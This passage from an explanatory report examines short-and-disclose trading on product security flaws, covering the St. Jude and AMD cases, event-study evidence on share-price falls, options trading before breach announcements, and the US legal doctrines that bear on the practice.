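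Both were partly right. According to Mott in *AMD Ships Vulnerability Patches To Ecosystem Partners*, AMD said in early May that it had sent its partners patches for all the flaws in its server chips, and for the chipset flaws in every product, within about 30 days of CTS's notice. So the chipset did not need new hardware. But seven weeks after the announcement, customers were still waiting, because the partners were still testing those patches and AMD had not yet sent out patches for its other products.

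CTS defended its one-day notice on the grounds that it expected AMD to need many months, perhaps a year, to fix the flaws. Finders usually give makers a 90-day embargo because they will publish the details when it ends, but CTS said it would never publish them. Ilia Luk-Zilberman, its technology chief, added in *Response to the amdflaws publication* that companies almost never warn customers during an embargo. He proposed telling the public and the maker together on the first day and releasing no technical details until a fix exists.

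The argument has some merit, since CTS left out the technical detail and AMD knew of no attack that had used the flaws. But with no patch to install, AMD's customers could do little with the warning except buy something else. The forecast also looks poor in hindsight. By about day 50, AMD had patches for its server chips and chipsets in final testing, so a 90-day embargo would probably have covered much of the work. Cutress asked whether CTS would have handled two major processor flaws revealed that January, Meltdown and Spectre, in the same way. Yaron Luk-Zilberman said it would depend on the circumstances. Trail of Bits had advised CTS to report through a CERT, a centre that coordinates such disclosures. CTS submitted the flaws to the American one but went public without waiting for a reply.

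Withholding the details also hurt CTS's credibility, as it had hurt Muddy Waters's. Ilia Luk-Zilberman conceded that his model had "a huge problem", because the public could not check the claims. He wished CTS had hired five outside reviewers instead of one.

### What happened to the shares

AMD's shares were at about $11.51 before the announcement. They moved between $11.10 and $12.04 on heavy trading and closed at $11.64, up about 1%. Before borrowing costs, a trader who shorted at $11.51 would have been ahead by 41 cents a share at the day's low and behind by 13 cents at the close. Viceroy's result depends on when it sold the shares and when it bought them back, and the press accounts give neither date.

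### The two cases compared

| | St. Jude, August 2016 | AMD, March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the maker | None, though US agencies received a version of the report | One day |
| Who held the position | Muddy Waters, which gave MedSec a share of the profit | Viceroy; CTS wrote that it "may" have had an interest |
| Severity | An attacker within radio range could change or disable a heart implant's treatment | An attacker who already controlled a computer could hide in it and stay |
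| Confirmation | St. Jude denied the claims; the FDA confirmed flaws after 137 days | AMD confirmed the flaws within eight days |
| Share price on the first day | Down about 5% | Up about 1% |

AMD confirmed its flaws much sooner than St. Jude did, partly because CTS gave it more information. On the Monday, AMD received working code and step-by-step instructions, which Trail of Bits had already followed without help, whereas MedSec gave St. Jude nothing. St. Jude also had reasons to resist, since it had a lawsuit and a pending takeover to protect. Still, a short seller who hands over the evidence makes it harder for the company to deny a real flaw and easier to disprove a false one.

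Muddy Waters was much more open than CTS about money, disclosing both its own interest and MedSec's. CTS said only that it "may have" an interest, so readers could not tell whether this was routine legal caution or a description of an actual trade.

In both cases the flaws were real, but the business forecasts were badly wrong. St. Jude did not halt its sales, AMD did not go bankrupt, and both companies turned to software updates. Other researchers can eventually check whether an attack works, but no one can check a revenue prediction on the day it appears. The people making these predictions stood to profit if investors believed them.

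The difference in share price is harder to interpret. An attack on a heart implant is more frightening than one that needs administrator rights, and the products at issue brought in nearly half of St. Jude's revenue. But Abbott's pending purchase distorted St. Jude's price, and AMD's shares were volatile that day. Two cases are too few to separate these causes.

### Other cases and near misses

A short seller is publicly known to have bet on newly found product flaws in only two cases, St. Jude and AMD. St. Jude is the only one in which the finder and the short seller openly worked together. Three other episodes often come up in discussions of the subject, but none is a completed case.

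**Andrew Auernheimer's fund, 2014.** In 2010, Auernheimer, a hacker known online as "weev", helped collect the e-mail addresses of 114,000 iPad users from an AT&T website and gave them to the news site Gawker. A jury convicted him, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in April 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. Within weeks of his release, he announced a hedge fund called TRO LLC, a pun on "troll" (Orrick, *TRO LLC*, 2014).

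He set out the plan in The New Republic (2014). When someone connected with the fund found a careless privacy failure at a public web service, the fund would short the company's shares and then tell the media. He said he wanted to let researchers earn a living without secretly selling flaws to governments. On CNBC he also talked about buying put options, according to Business Insider's *Infamous Hacker 'Weev' Went On CNBC To Explain The Fascinating Hedge Fund*.

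The plan closely matches the definition and came two years before St. Jude, so Muddy Waters and MedSec did not invent the idea. But Auernheimer was still trying to raise the money from the public after his release, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Tro LLC is Crowdfunding for Hedge Fund to Allow Developers to Disclose*. There is no public evidence that the fund ever placed a trade.

**Grizzly Research and Temu, 2023.** In September 2023 the short seller Grizzly Research accused the shopping app Temu of containing spyware. The New York-listed shares of Temu's Chinese owner, PDD, fell as much as 7.2% that day and closed 4.9% lower, according to Yu, in *PDD's Temu comes under short seller attack*. This looks like short-and-disclose, because a short seller published technical claims about a product and the share price dropped.

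But Grizzly alleged that PDD had built the spying functions on purpose, whereas a vulnerability is a mistake. It said only that it "strongly" suspected PDD of selling stolen data or intending to, as quoted in TipRanks' *Grizzly says PDD 'a dying fraudulent company,' TEMU app 'hidden spyware'*. The report also covered matters unrelated to software, such as fake orders and an estimated loss of $30 on each sale, so the 4.9% cannot be attributed to the security claims alone. Reports of malware in PDD's main Chinese app had already hurt the shares that spring, according to The Bamboo Works. GMT Research judged in *Pinduoduo Inc (PDD US)* (2023) that Grizzly's allegations had no material effect on the price, presumably looking beyond the first day. The episode is best classed as ordinary activist short selling with a technical subject.

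**DarkSide's offer, 2021.** DarkSide was a ransomware group that locked companies' files, stole data and demanded payment. On 20 April 2021 it posted an offer to traders, which SC Magazine reproduced. If a listed company refused to pay, DarkSide would tell traders before naming the company publicly, so that they could profit when the shares fell.

DarkSide's offer fails the definition because the group would have been publishing news of its own break-in, not a flaw in a product. It resembles extortion, with the threatened share price fall as extra pressure on the victim to pay. Allan Liska, a ransomware analyst, doubted that it would work because most victims' shares take no lasting hit, according to KnowBe4's *Ransomware Operators Threaten to Short Victims' Stocks*. The Record's *Ransomware gang wants to short the stock price of their victims* argued that regulators would probably notice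 any large bet. No trader is publicly known to have accepted the offer, but it shows that criminals had thought of combining early knowledge of a security problem with a short position.

### Why there may be more

Outsiders know about the St. Jude and AMD trades because the traders talked about them. Muddy Waters announced its position in St. Jude, and Perring confirmed Viceroy's position in AMD to reporters. A finder who quietly shorted a company's shares, reported a flaw through the normal channels and published on the agreed date would look like any other researcher. The trade would show up only in brokers' records, and someone would need a reason to check them.

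CTS's account of its business also suggests that some activity is hidden from the public. The company told Cutress that it mostly gave its findings to customers without publishing them, and that a customer could ask it to study another company's product. It mentioned competitors and financial institutions as possible customers of this kind. A customer could trade on such a report, and if someone later published the flaw, outsiders would not connect it to the trade.

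Press coverage also skews the list. All three companies had shares listed in the United States, and English-language reporters wrote most of the accounts. An attempt against a smaller company elsewhere, or one that didn't move the share price, might have gone unnoticed.

On the other hand, a trader who needs a large fall in the price usually needs a loud announcement, which attracts the kind of scrutiny that CTS received. The best-known cases are therefore probably a fair guide to attempts on the scale of St. Jude, but not to small, quiet ones. All of the episodes above date from 2023 or earlier, so we also can't tell from them whether anyone has tried this since AI systems began finding flaws in large numbers.

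## Do share prices fall enough to make it pay?

On average, share prices don't fall enough to make it pay. In the best-known study, software makers lost about 0.6% of their market value when someone announced a flaw in their products. Companies that suffer a breach tend to lose somewhat more, often 1% or 2%, and a few have lost far more. A short seller needs to profit only on the case she chooses, so the averages mainly show how unusual profitable cases are.

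### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to any one piece of news. If a company's shares fall 3% on the day a flaw becomes public, and the whole market falls 1%, the flaw explains only part of the drop. An event study estimates how much of the drop is due to the flaw.

The researcher takes a stretch of ordinary trading days before the news, often 100 or more, and calculates how the share usually moves when the market moves. That gives an expected return for the day of the news, meaning the percentage change the share would probably have had anyway. The abnormal return (AR) is the actual return minus the expected one:

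AR = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's return. Beta (β) measures how much the share usually moves with the market, and alpha (α) is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move.

An invented company has an alpha of 0.05% and a beta of 1.2. On the day of the news the market falls 1%, so the expected return is 0.05% − 1.2%, or −1.15%. The shares fall 3%, so the abnormal return is −1.85%. The next day the market rises 0.5%, so the expected return is 0.65%. The shares rise 1%, for an abnormal return of +0.35%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −1.5%.

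The days the researcher adds up are called the event window. Here a one-day window gives −1.85% and a two-day window gives −1.5%, because some of the first day's fall reversed. A longer window captures slow reactions and early leaks, but also more unrelated news.

Researchers then average the abnormal returns over many companies, since a single company could have had other news that day. The average reflects only the part of the news that investors didn't expect. If they already knew about a problem or expected one, its announcement will hardly move the price, even if the problem is expensive.

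### Flaws in products

News of a security flaw is often confused with news of a breach. A flaw concerns the company that made the product, while a breach concerns the company that intruders got into, which often did not make the faulty software. When attackers used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit in 2023, many companies other than its maker lost data. Most of the research concerns breaches.

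The main study of flaws is *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, by Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007). They collected 147 announcements about 18 software makers from newspapers and industry sources such as CERT, covering 1999 to 2004. On the day of an announcement, the maker lost about 0.6% of its value on average, a statistically significant drop.

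A fall in price can be statistically significant and still be of little use to a trader. Suppose unrelated news typically moves a share up or down by about 2% a day. If disclosing a flaw lowers the price by 0.6%, the shares still have nearly a four in ten chance of rising that day. Averaging over 147 announcements cancels out most of the unrelated movement and leaves an uncertainty of only about 0.17 percentage points. Telang and Wattal could therefore be confident that flaws lower prices on average, even though a trader with one flaw could not count on a fall.

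The data are also more than 20 years old. Software makers now routinely publish fixes for flaws, and investors have had two decades to get used to it, so the typical reaction to an ordinary flaw may well be smaller today. But the average probably understates the fall a short seller could cause, because most of the people who made these announcements were not trying to push the price down. A short seller seeks as much publicity as possible and adds a forecast of lost revenue. Even so, a well-publicized announcement can fail to lower the price, as when AMD's shares closed about 1% higher after Viceroy valued them at zero.

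### Breaches in which intruders got in

Early studies of breaches found larger falls. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found that breached companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement. Goel and Shawky (2009), in *Estimating the Market Impact of Security Breach Announcements on Firm Values*, put the loss at about 1% in the days around the announcement. But Arcuri and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Information Security Breaches on Stock Returns*, studied 128 disclosures and found an average fall of only 0.3% from the day before the announcement to the day after.

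Georgios Spanos and Lefteris Angelis reviewed 45 studies from 37 papers, published from 2003 to 2015, in *The Impact of Information Security Events to the Stock Market* (2016). Of these studies, 75.6% found a statistically significant effect on share prices. According to the summary by Mitts and Talley, 20 of the 25 studies of attacked companies found a significant fall and none found a significant rise. Several other studies found that share prices rose for companies selling security products, presumably because investors expected them to gain customers.

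The review is good evidence that breaches usually lower share prices, but weaker evidence of how much, because it counts significant results whether the fall was 0.3% or 3%. Journals also publish significant results more readily than null ones, so the true share of studies that find an effect is probably lower than three quarters.

More recent work suggests that the day of the announcement may be the wrong day to measure the fall in share prices. *The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) used records of offers to sell stolen company data on the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software. It covered companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange from 2020 to early 2025 and started with 215 breaches that the companies had disclosed. Offers peaked three to four months before the disclosure.

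Brau and colleagues then used these offers to estimate when each breach had happened, which was usually four to five months before the company announced it. The shares reacted little to the announcement, but they fell significantly after the estimated date of the breach. If this is right, earlier event studies understated shareholders' losses, because much of the fall came before the announcement.

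All 30 of the listed companies that lost data through MOVEit lost it at the same time, but the first disclosed the loss four to five months later, and the largest group took more than a year. Part of the reason may be that stolen data is hard to trace to its source unless the company discloses the breach, which Institutional Investor's *First the Cyberattack Hits Then the Insider Trading* describes as a disincentive to disclose.

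One reason for caution about the dark-web results is that two of the five researchers work for Cyber Intelligence House, which sells dark-web monitoring, supplied the data and benefits if its data looks useful. Another is that some sellers advertise data that is old or does not exist, so the researchers tried to exclude such listings by counting only high and sustained activity. They found as many "shadow breaches", in which data seemed to be on sale but no disclosure followed, as disclosed breaches. Some of the shadow breaches may not be breaches at all, although the companies' shares did fall afterwards.

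These results do not carry over directly to short-and-disclose. News of a breach can leak early because the intruders want to sell what they took, so the share price may fall before the announcement. If the finder of a flaw has told nobody about it, the whole price reaction should come on the day of publication.

### Trading before companies announce breaches

Early knowledge of a breach might affect the market for put options as well as share prices, and Mitts and Talley looked for signs of it there. They started with 4,580 breaches from 2010 to 2015 listed by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit organisation. Only 145 matched a company with listed shares, because most of the victims were private companies, public bodies or charities. Mitts and Talley then dropped companies with too few similar firms or too little options trading, which left 46 breaches for their first comparison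 and 51 for their second.

To estimate how much trading there would have been without a breach, the researchers matched each breached company with companies that had announced none, drawing on a pool of more than 3,000 observations. They matched on industry, market value, assets, income and liabilities.

They used two measures of put-option activity. Open interest is the number of contracts outstanding at a given time, and volume is the number that change hands over a period. If one trader buys ten newly created contracts, both rise by ten. If she then sells them to someone else, volume rises by another ten and open interest stays the same.

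In the first comparison, Mitts and Talley looked at the 60 days before each announcement. Open interest was 0.36 to 0.75 log points higher at the breached companies, depending on which features they used for matching, and volume was 0.53 to 1.28 log points higher. With every feature included, the gaps were 0.70 and 1.28. Because log points are differences between logarithms, this means that open interest was about twice as high (e^0.70 ≈ 2.0) and volume about 3.6 times as high.

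Mitts and Talley describe the same gaps as roughly 15% and 79%, dividing each gap by the average of the logged values. This does not give the percentage difference in trading, and it makes the gaps look much smaller than they are.

But a large gap may have little to do with the breach. A well-known retailer might attract both more hackers and more options traders than a lesser-known company of the same size. The second comparison deals with this by measuring each company against its own past. Mitts and Talley used the period from 16 to 8 months before the announcement as a baseline and tested whether put trading rose more from that baseline at the breached companies than at the matched ones.

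It did, but by much less. The extra rise was 0.26 to 0.32 log points for open interest, or about 30% to 38%, and 0.23 to 0.36 for volume, or about 26% to 43%. The two comparisons cover different periods, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the drop suggests a good part of the first gap came from lasting differences between the companies.

Two details weaken the second result further. Mitts and Talley chose the eight-month dividing line partly because trading at the two groups of companies visibly began to separate around then, which made them more likely to find a difference. And the gap in volume came mostly from a fall in trading at the matched companies, not from a rise at the breached ones. The result for open interest looks sounder, because the number of contracts rose at the breached companies.

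Mitts and Talley concluded that traders often learn of breaches early and profit from them. But they measured trading, not profits, and could not see who the traders were. Investors also buy put options to insure shares they already own, and these buyers may know nothing about a breach.

### Hackers, employees or somebody else

Mitts and Talley warn that some of the early traders may have been employees of the breached companies. Bloomberg View's *Is Insider Guessing Illegal* (2018), written about Equifax, distinguishes an employee who knows about a breach from one who sells because of "a vague bad feeling", but both sales would look the same in the trading data.

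The timing gives some support to the employee explanation. Brau and colleagues report that, among 385 breaches with known dates, companies took an average of 42 days to discover the breach and another 89 days to disclose it. In a typical case, then, people inside the company, its outside lawyers and the specialists it hired to investigate would have known about the breach throughout the 60 days that Mitts and Talley examined in their first comparison. However, these breaches date from 2019 or later, and the delays may have been different in 2010 to 2015.

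*Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets* (Piccotti and Wang, 2019) found two bursts of unusual activity before a breach was announced, one beginning about nine months before and the other about three months before. In both, investors traded and held more put options, both in total and relative to call options, which gain when a share price rises. The later burst began about when an average company finds out about a breach. The earlier one began well before that, which fits better with trading by the intruders or their contacts. It would also fit an explanation unrelated to security, such as investors worrying about companies that were already badly run.

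Piccotti and Wang also found lower spreads, the gaps between the prices at which dealers buy and sell. They count this as support for informed trading, but dealers usually widen the spread to protect themselves when they suspect that a customer knows something. Perhaps the dealers suspected nothing, or the extra trading made the options cheaper to trade.

Brau and colleagues also saw signs of informed trading in the weeks when offers of stolen data were unusually high. Three teams using different methods have now found unusual trading before companies announced breaches, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but none of them could identify the traders.

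All three teams also started from breaches, and none searched for trading before someone published a flaw in a product.

### Why some people doubted the trade would pay

Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, read an early version of the Mitts and Talley paper and doubted that trading on a company's weak security would make much money. His reason, given in *Is Cyber-Insider Trading Illegal?*, was that "cybersecurity breaches tend not to be such bad news." The average falls in share price are mostly small, which supports his view.

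Justine Bone, whose company MedSec had supplied the research on St. Jude, presented short selling on security flaws as a new way to pay for security research and hold careless companies to account. But in *The First Cyber Short*, her slides for the Belgian security conference BruCON, Bone (2017) cautioned that even when all the conditions are right, "there still may be no trade". She described readiness for lawsuits as a normal cost of the business, and closed by advising other researchers not to try short selling at home.

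Bone's slides also list a 40% fall in Equifax's share price alongside general studies that found falls of 2% and 5%. Anyone who judges the trade by Equifax, the case people remember, will expect far too much.

The investor in the earlier example sold 1,000 borrowed shares at $50. If a flaw takes 0.6% off the price, she gains 30 cents a share, or $300. A month's borrowing costs her $250, which leaves $50. A 2.1% fall, the highest of the breach averages above, would leave her $800. A 40% fall would leave almost $20,000, but she cannot know in advance that the flaw she has found will lead to a fall like Equifax's.

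The short seller must also pay for the research, and MedSec's took more than 18 months. To recover $1 million in research costs from a 0.6% fall, she would have to short about $167 million worth of shares, before counting the cost of borrowing them. Selling that many borrowed shares could push the price down before she had finished, and the trade would be hard to hide from regulators.

There are too few cases to measure the average return from shorting a company's shares and then disclosing a flaw. St. Jude's shares fell about 5% on the first day, more than eight times the average fall after a flaw is disclosed, but the takeover makes that figure hard to use as evidence. The trade probably isn't profitable for a typical flaw, though it might be for a rare, frightening one.

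### The encryption warning of December 2026

AI systems have since begun to produce security news that concerns far more than one company's product. PBS News' *Bitcoin falls sharply while U.S. stocks swing* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency said AI companies had told it about recent discoveries. The agency warned that these discoveries, combined with advances in quantum computing, could mean "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Such systems protect bank transfers, private messages and much else.

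Bitcoin, a digital currency that relies on cryptography to prove who owns each coin, reacted most clearly. It fell almost 14% the next day, then partly recovered to about $54,265, still down more than 8% (The Korea Times, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026). On Friday it dropped another 4.3% to $51,132.

Bitcoin was already falling. It had lost almost a quarter of its value in November, or about 1% a day, so a one-day fall of 8% still stands out. Nic Puckrin, an analyst who founded the website Coin Bureau, said the selloff differed from most others that year because it came from worries about the underlying technology. He added that Anthropic's published findings did not directly threaten bitcoin, according to Morningstar's *Bitcoin Falls on Mounting Encryption Security Concerns* (2026). If he is right, investors were reacting to what the AI companies might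 have found but not published.

The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell as much as 0.8% early on Thursday but recovered to stand 0.1% higher, according to KSL's *Bitcoin falls sharply, while US stocks swing*.

The Associated Press's reports show how difficult it is to identify the cause of a fall in share prices on the day it happens. In the morning, *Bitcoin drops toward $53,000, and U.S. stocks slip after a warning* (Choe, 2026) linked the fall to the encryption warning. About two hours later, Choe's new version of the report had a headline about Nvidia. An event study could help separate the two possible causes, for example by comparing companies that depend heavily on encryption with similar companies that do not, but a few days of prices are not enough for a reliable answer.

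The bitcoin fall shows that security news from AI can move a price by far more than the averages for flaws and breaches. However, bitcoin is a poor guide to how a company's shares would react. It has no maker to promise a fix within a month, and no sales or profits to support its price if confidence in the technology weakens. A company can usually repair a flaw in one product and keep selling, as St. Jude and AMD did.

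The warning also came from a government agency that had spoken to the AI companies, so investors had reason to believe it. A short seller, by contrast, has to persuade investors while admitting that she profits if they believe her.

Flaws that AI finds in a single company's products are a closer comparison but harder to study. A maker may fix dozens of them in one update, and an event study cannot separate their effects on that day's share price. Investors who see such updates every month may also come to expect them, and then even a serious flaw would move the price only if it stood out from the rest.

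## Is short-and-disclose legal?

In the United States, short-and-disclose is probably legal if the flaw is real, the finder discovered it lawfully and the short seller does not mislead anyone about her own trading. No court has ruled on the whole arrangement, and St. Jude's defamation suit ended in a settlement. The answer therefore depends on older statutes and court decisions that addressed other problems. This is general information, not legal advice.

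Three invented cases help separate the doctrines. A researcher buys a smart lock in a shop, takes it apart and finds that someone standing at the door can open it with a phone. She shorts the lockmaker's shares and publishes what she found. In the exaggerated version, she writes that criminals can open all the company's locks over the internet, which she knows is untrue. In the stolen version, she instead breaks into the lockmaker's network, copies its private list of unfixed flaws, shorts the shares and publishes the list.

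| US doctrine | True finding | Exaggerated finding | Stolen finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market manipulation | Probably lawful | Fraud, if she knew the claim was false | Adds little if the list is accurate |
| Insider trading | Lawful, since she owes nobody a duty | Exaggeration makes no difference | Fraud if she lied to get in, and unsettled if she did not |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No offence in testing her own lock | No offence in testing her own lock | A crime, whether or not she trades |
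| Defamation | No valid claim | Possible claim | No valid claim if the list is accurate |

### Market manipulation

The main US rule against securities fraud is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. It bans deceptive schemes, false statements about important facts, and statements that mislead because they leave out an important fact. It applies to anyone, including people with no connection to the company. The government must also prove that the person meant to deceive or, in most courts, acted recklessly.

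In *SEC v. Masri*, which a federal judge in New York decided in 2007, the SEC accused an investor of buying shares just before the market closed to push up the closing price and avoid a loss on options he had sold. Mitts and Talley quote the judge's statement that manipulation requires someone to put "inaccurate information into the market". A purchase intended only to lift the price can do that, because other investors take it as a sign of real demand.

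A true report of a security flaw does not mislead investors. The researcher wants the price to fall, but it falls because investors have learned something accurate. She shorts the shares because she expects them to lose value once the flaw is public, which is an ordinary reason to sell.

Her exaggerated report is very likely fraud, because whether a criminal can open the lock over the internet is a factual matter and she knows it can't be done.

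Forecasts, such as Viceroy's value of $0.00 for AMD's shares, are harder to judge because they are opinions. The US Supreme Court considered misleading opinions in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's statements in a document for selling its shares. An opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it or leaves out facts that undercut the basis a reader would assume it has. Someone who sincerely believes a poor forecast has usually not committed fraud. It is therefore easier to hold short sellers liable for false technical claims than for bad revenue predictions, which were the bigger problem in the reports on St. Jude and AMD.

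### Insider trading

US law bans people from trading on important secret information in breach of a duty, but knowing more than others does not by itself make a trade illegal. A company's directors and employees owe such a duty to its shareholders, which is why prosecutors could charge the two Equifax employees.

The Supreme Court extended the idea in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner at a law firm whose client was secretly planning to buy the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4 million when the bid became public. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but the Court held that he had committed fraud by secretly using information that belonged to his firm and its client. Lawyers call this the misappropriation theory.

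The lock researcher has no such duty, like other outsiders who take a product apart, and nobody entrusted her with the information. Exaggerating the flaw would not create a duty.

Under an SEC rule, someone who agrees to keep information confidential owes a duty to the person who shared it. If the lockmaker hires a consultant to test its locks under a confidentiality agreement, the consultant cannot lawfully trade on what he finds, even if it is the same flaw that the researcher found at home.

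The law is less clear on trading under an embargo. A supplier who hears about a flaw under an embargo and shorts the maker's shares is using someone else's secret, but when a finder agrees to an embargo on her own discovery, it is hard to say whom she would defraud by trading. Courts have also disagreed about whether a promise of secrecy includes a promise not to trade. In the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban, a Texas judge held in 2009 that it did not. An appeals court set that ruling aside the next year, and a jury eventually cleared Cuban.

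Someone who buys a finder's research is usually in the same legal position as the finder. Under *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a person who receives a tip is liable only if the tipper breached a duty for personal benefit. If CTS found AMD's flaws independently, clients who bought its early summary could probably have traded on it without breaking insider-trading law.

### Trading on hacked information

The ordinary theories of insider trading depend on a breach of duty, so they are hard to apply to someone who steals a finding from a company she owes no duty to and trades on it. *SEC v. Dorozhko* was the main attempt to fill this gap. In 2007 someone hacked into a server holding the unpublished quarterly results of IMS Health, a healthcare data company. The SEC identified the hacker as Oleksandr Dorozhko, a Ukrainian trader. He had spent about $42,000 on put options that were days from expiring,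 and he made about $286,000 overnight when the poor results came out.

A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2009 that the SEC did not need to show a breach of duty if a hacker had lied. The judges wrote that pretending to be someone else to get into a computer is "plainly 'deceptive'". But they doubted that exploiting a weakness in computer code was deception, since it might simply be theft, and sent the case back to the lower court.

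That doubt matters here because security researchers specialise in weaknesses in code. If the lock researcher logs in to the company's network with an employee's stolen password, she has deceived someone, but if she gets in through an unpatched flaw, a court might find that she stole the list without deceiving anyone. Mitts and Talley point out that securities law could therefore fail to cover people who are "merely guileless thieves".

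The SEC has tried to base its hacking cases on deception. In 2015 it sued a group that had traded on press releases taken from newswire companies. The SEC stressed in its complaint that the hackers used stolen usernames and passwords and planted code that deleted evidence of the attack. It added that the traders spread their trades across more than ten brokerage firms and labelled some payments to the hackers as purchases of "technological equipment".

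Judges in that case were receptive to the SEC's theory. In another case, over the hacking of two New York law firms, a judge ruled for the SEC in 2017, but by default judgment, because the defendants did not contest the case. Some lawyers think the SEC is stretching the law. Andrew Vollmer argued in 2016 that the government could have charged the newswire hackers with other crimes, and that "some bad acts are not securities fraud".

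In 2019 Mitts and Talley knew of no court that had firmly adopted the theory, but juries have since accepted it. In 2023 a Boston jury convicted Vladislav Klyushin, a Russian businessman, of securities fraud and computer crimes for trading on stolen earnings reports, in a scheme that made about $90 million. A trader who uses stolen information to short and disclose therefore risks conviction, even if some lawyers still dispute the theory.

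### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) makes it a crime to get into someone else's computer without permission. Courts have applied it to nearly any computer connected to the internet, and Mitts and Talley note that it does not always require an intent to defraud. It applies to a researcher who gets a finding by breaking into a computer, whether or not the researcher trades on it.

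Anti-hacking law does not normally apply to tests on a lock the researcher owns, because she can give herself permission. But many products run mostly on the maker's servers, and a researcher who probes a company's website without permission may be breaking the law even if the flaw she finds is real and she takes nothing. MedSec was safer in this respect because it tested monitors it had bought.

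In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It defined this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the products concerned and their users. It gave extortion as an example of bad faith.

A short seller fits this definition awkwardly. She could argue that publishing the flaw makes users safer and that the trade merely funds the work. A prosecutor could answer that someone who publishes before a fix exists, and gains more the worse the news sounds, is using the results primarily to make money. If her access was unauthorised, I think she would struggle to meet the "solely" and "primarily" requirements. The policy also does not bind the states, which have their own computer crime laws,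 or stop a company from suing.

Companies have little to gain from suing under the CFAA, however. They can recover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, but they can recover lost revenue only if the intrusion interrupted their service. Suppose the lockmaker spends $200,000 on its investigation and the news reduces its market value by $50 million. If its systems kept running, it could recover at most the $200,000. Mitts and Talley conclude that criminal prosecutors would have to do most of the enforcement, without a specialist regulator like the SEC to help them with CFAA cases. A trader who had no contact with the hacker would probably not be liable under the Act.

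### Defamation

A company can sue someone who publishes a damaging false statement of fact about it. In the US, it generally has to prove the statement was false if the subject is of public concern, as the security of a widely used product usually is. A well-known company may also have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it.

The true report on the lock is therefore safe in principle, although the researcher may have to spend a lot defending it. The claim that criminals can open the locks over the internet is false and specific, so the lockmaker could sue over it. "These locks are a disgrace" is an opinion and would usually be safe.

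Some states also let defendants get weak suits over public issues dismissed early. GTX Global sued the short seller Andrew Left over a 2005 article, and a court dismissed the case in 2007 under California's version of such a law. Left later faced legal trouble under other laws.

### Why trading on a genuine flaw looked safe in 2019

Mitts and Talley considered people who use computer queries to find genuine flaws, trade on them and then expose them, as Muddy Waters and MedSec allegedly did. They concluded that such people "would face little scrutiny under current law". Publishing true information is not manipulation, a finder who owes no duty is not an insider, and the CFAA was untested in such cases and offered companies little compensation.

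They did not think this was a good result, and argued that this kind of trading deserves more legal scrutiny than ordinary trading on private information because the profits could pay for hacking and push companies into wasteful defensive spending.

The conclusion still describes these doctrines well, except that "computer queries" may be unlawful if the researcher sends them to someone else's computer without permission. But the conclusion depends on what the report says about the product, and prosecutors in the Left case concentrated on what a short seller says about himself.

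### The case against Andrew Left

Andrew Left ran Citron Research, which published opinions, many of them on Twitter, on whether companies' shares were overvalued or undervalued. He also often gave his opinions on television. In July 2024 prosecutors charged him with a securities fraud scheme, 17 counts of securities fraud and one count of lying to investigators, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Andrew Left*.

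Left allegedly took a position in a company, often through options that were about to expire, and then published a dramatic opinion, usually with a target price far from the current one. Once the price moved, he allegedly closed the position within hours, long before the price came near his target. The alleged pattern included bets on rising prices as well as falling ones.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* describes a trade in the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2018. Left bought call options and then tweeted "Citron buys $NVDA", saying the shares would reach $165 before $120. They were trading at about $143.64, so $165 was about 15% higher. Less than two hours later, with the price up about 5%, he sold everything he had bought before the tweet and made at least $960,000.

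The prosecutors also accused him of plainer lies. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Andrew Left Found Guilty of Securities Fraud* describes their account of his trade in Roku, which makes video streaming devices. In January 2019 Left shorted the shares, called them "uninvestible" on Twitter and then wrote that he was watching "from the side". According to the government, he made $700,000 on his short position that day. On another occasion he said on CNBC that he had covered only a "small size" of a short position when he had already closed most of it.

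Left testified that there was nothing wrong with profiting from the reaction to his opinions. Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* quotes him telling the jurors, "I say what I believe. I speak truth."

On 1 June 2026 the jury convicted Andrew Left of the scheme and of 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four. Prosecutors said he made at least $21 million from the scheme. *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, calls the case the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller that focused on his trading rather than on false research. Fenwick describes his conduct as a "short and distort" scheme, although some of the companies he criticised turned out to have problems with regulators.

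### The instruction on half-truths

A half-truth is an accurate statement that misleads because of what the speaker leaves out. Suppose a short seller writes that a $50 share is worth $20 and that she is betting against it. She doesn't mention that she has already placed an order to buy back all her shares at $46 that afternoon. Both statements may be true, but a reader could easily think she is waiting for the price to fall to $20.

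Prosecutors argued that Left's posts misled people in this way. He had published a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. Edwin Dorsey, a newsletter writer who watched most of the trial, wrote in Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* that the prosecutors argued Left said he "may" trade when he knew he would. The jurors asked for more information about the disclaimer before reaching their verdict.

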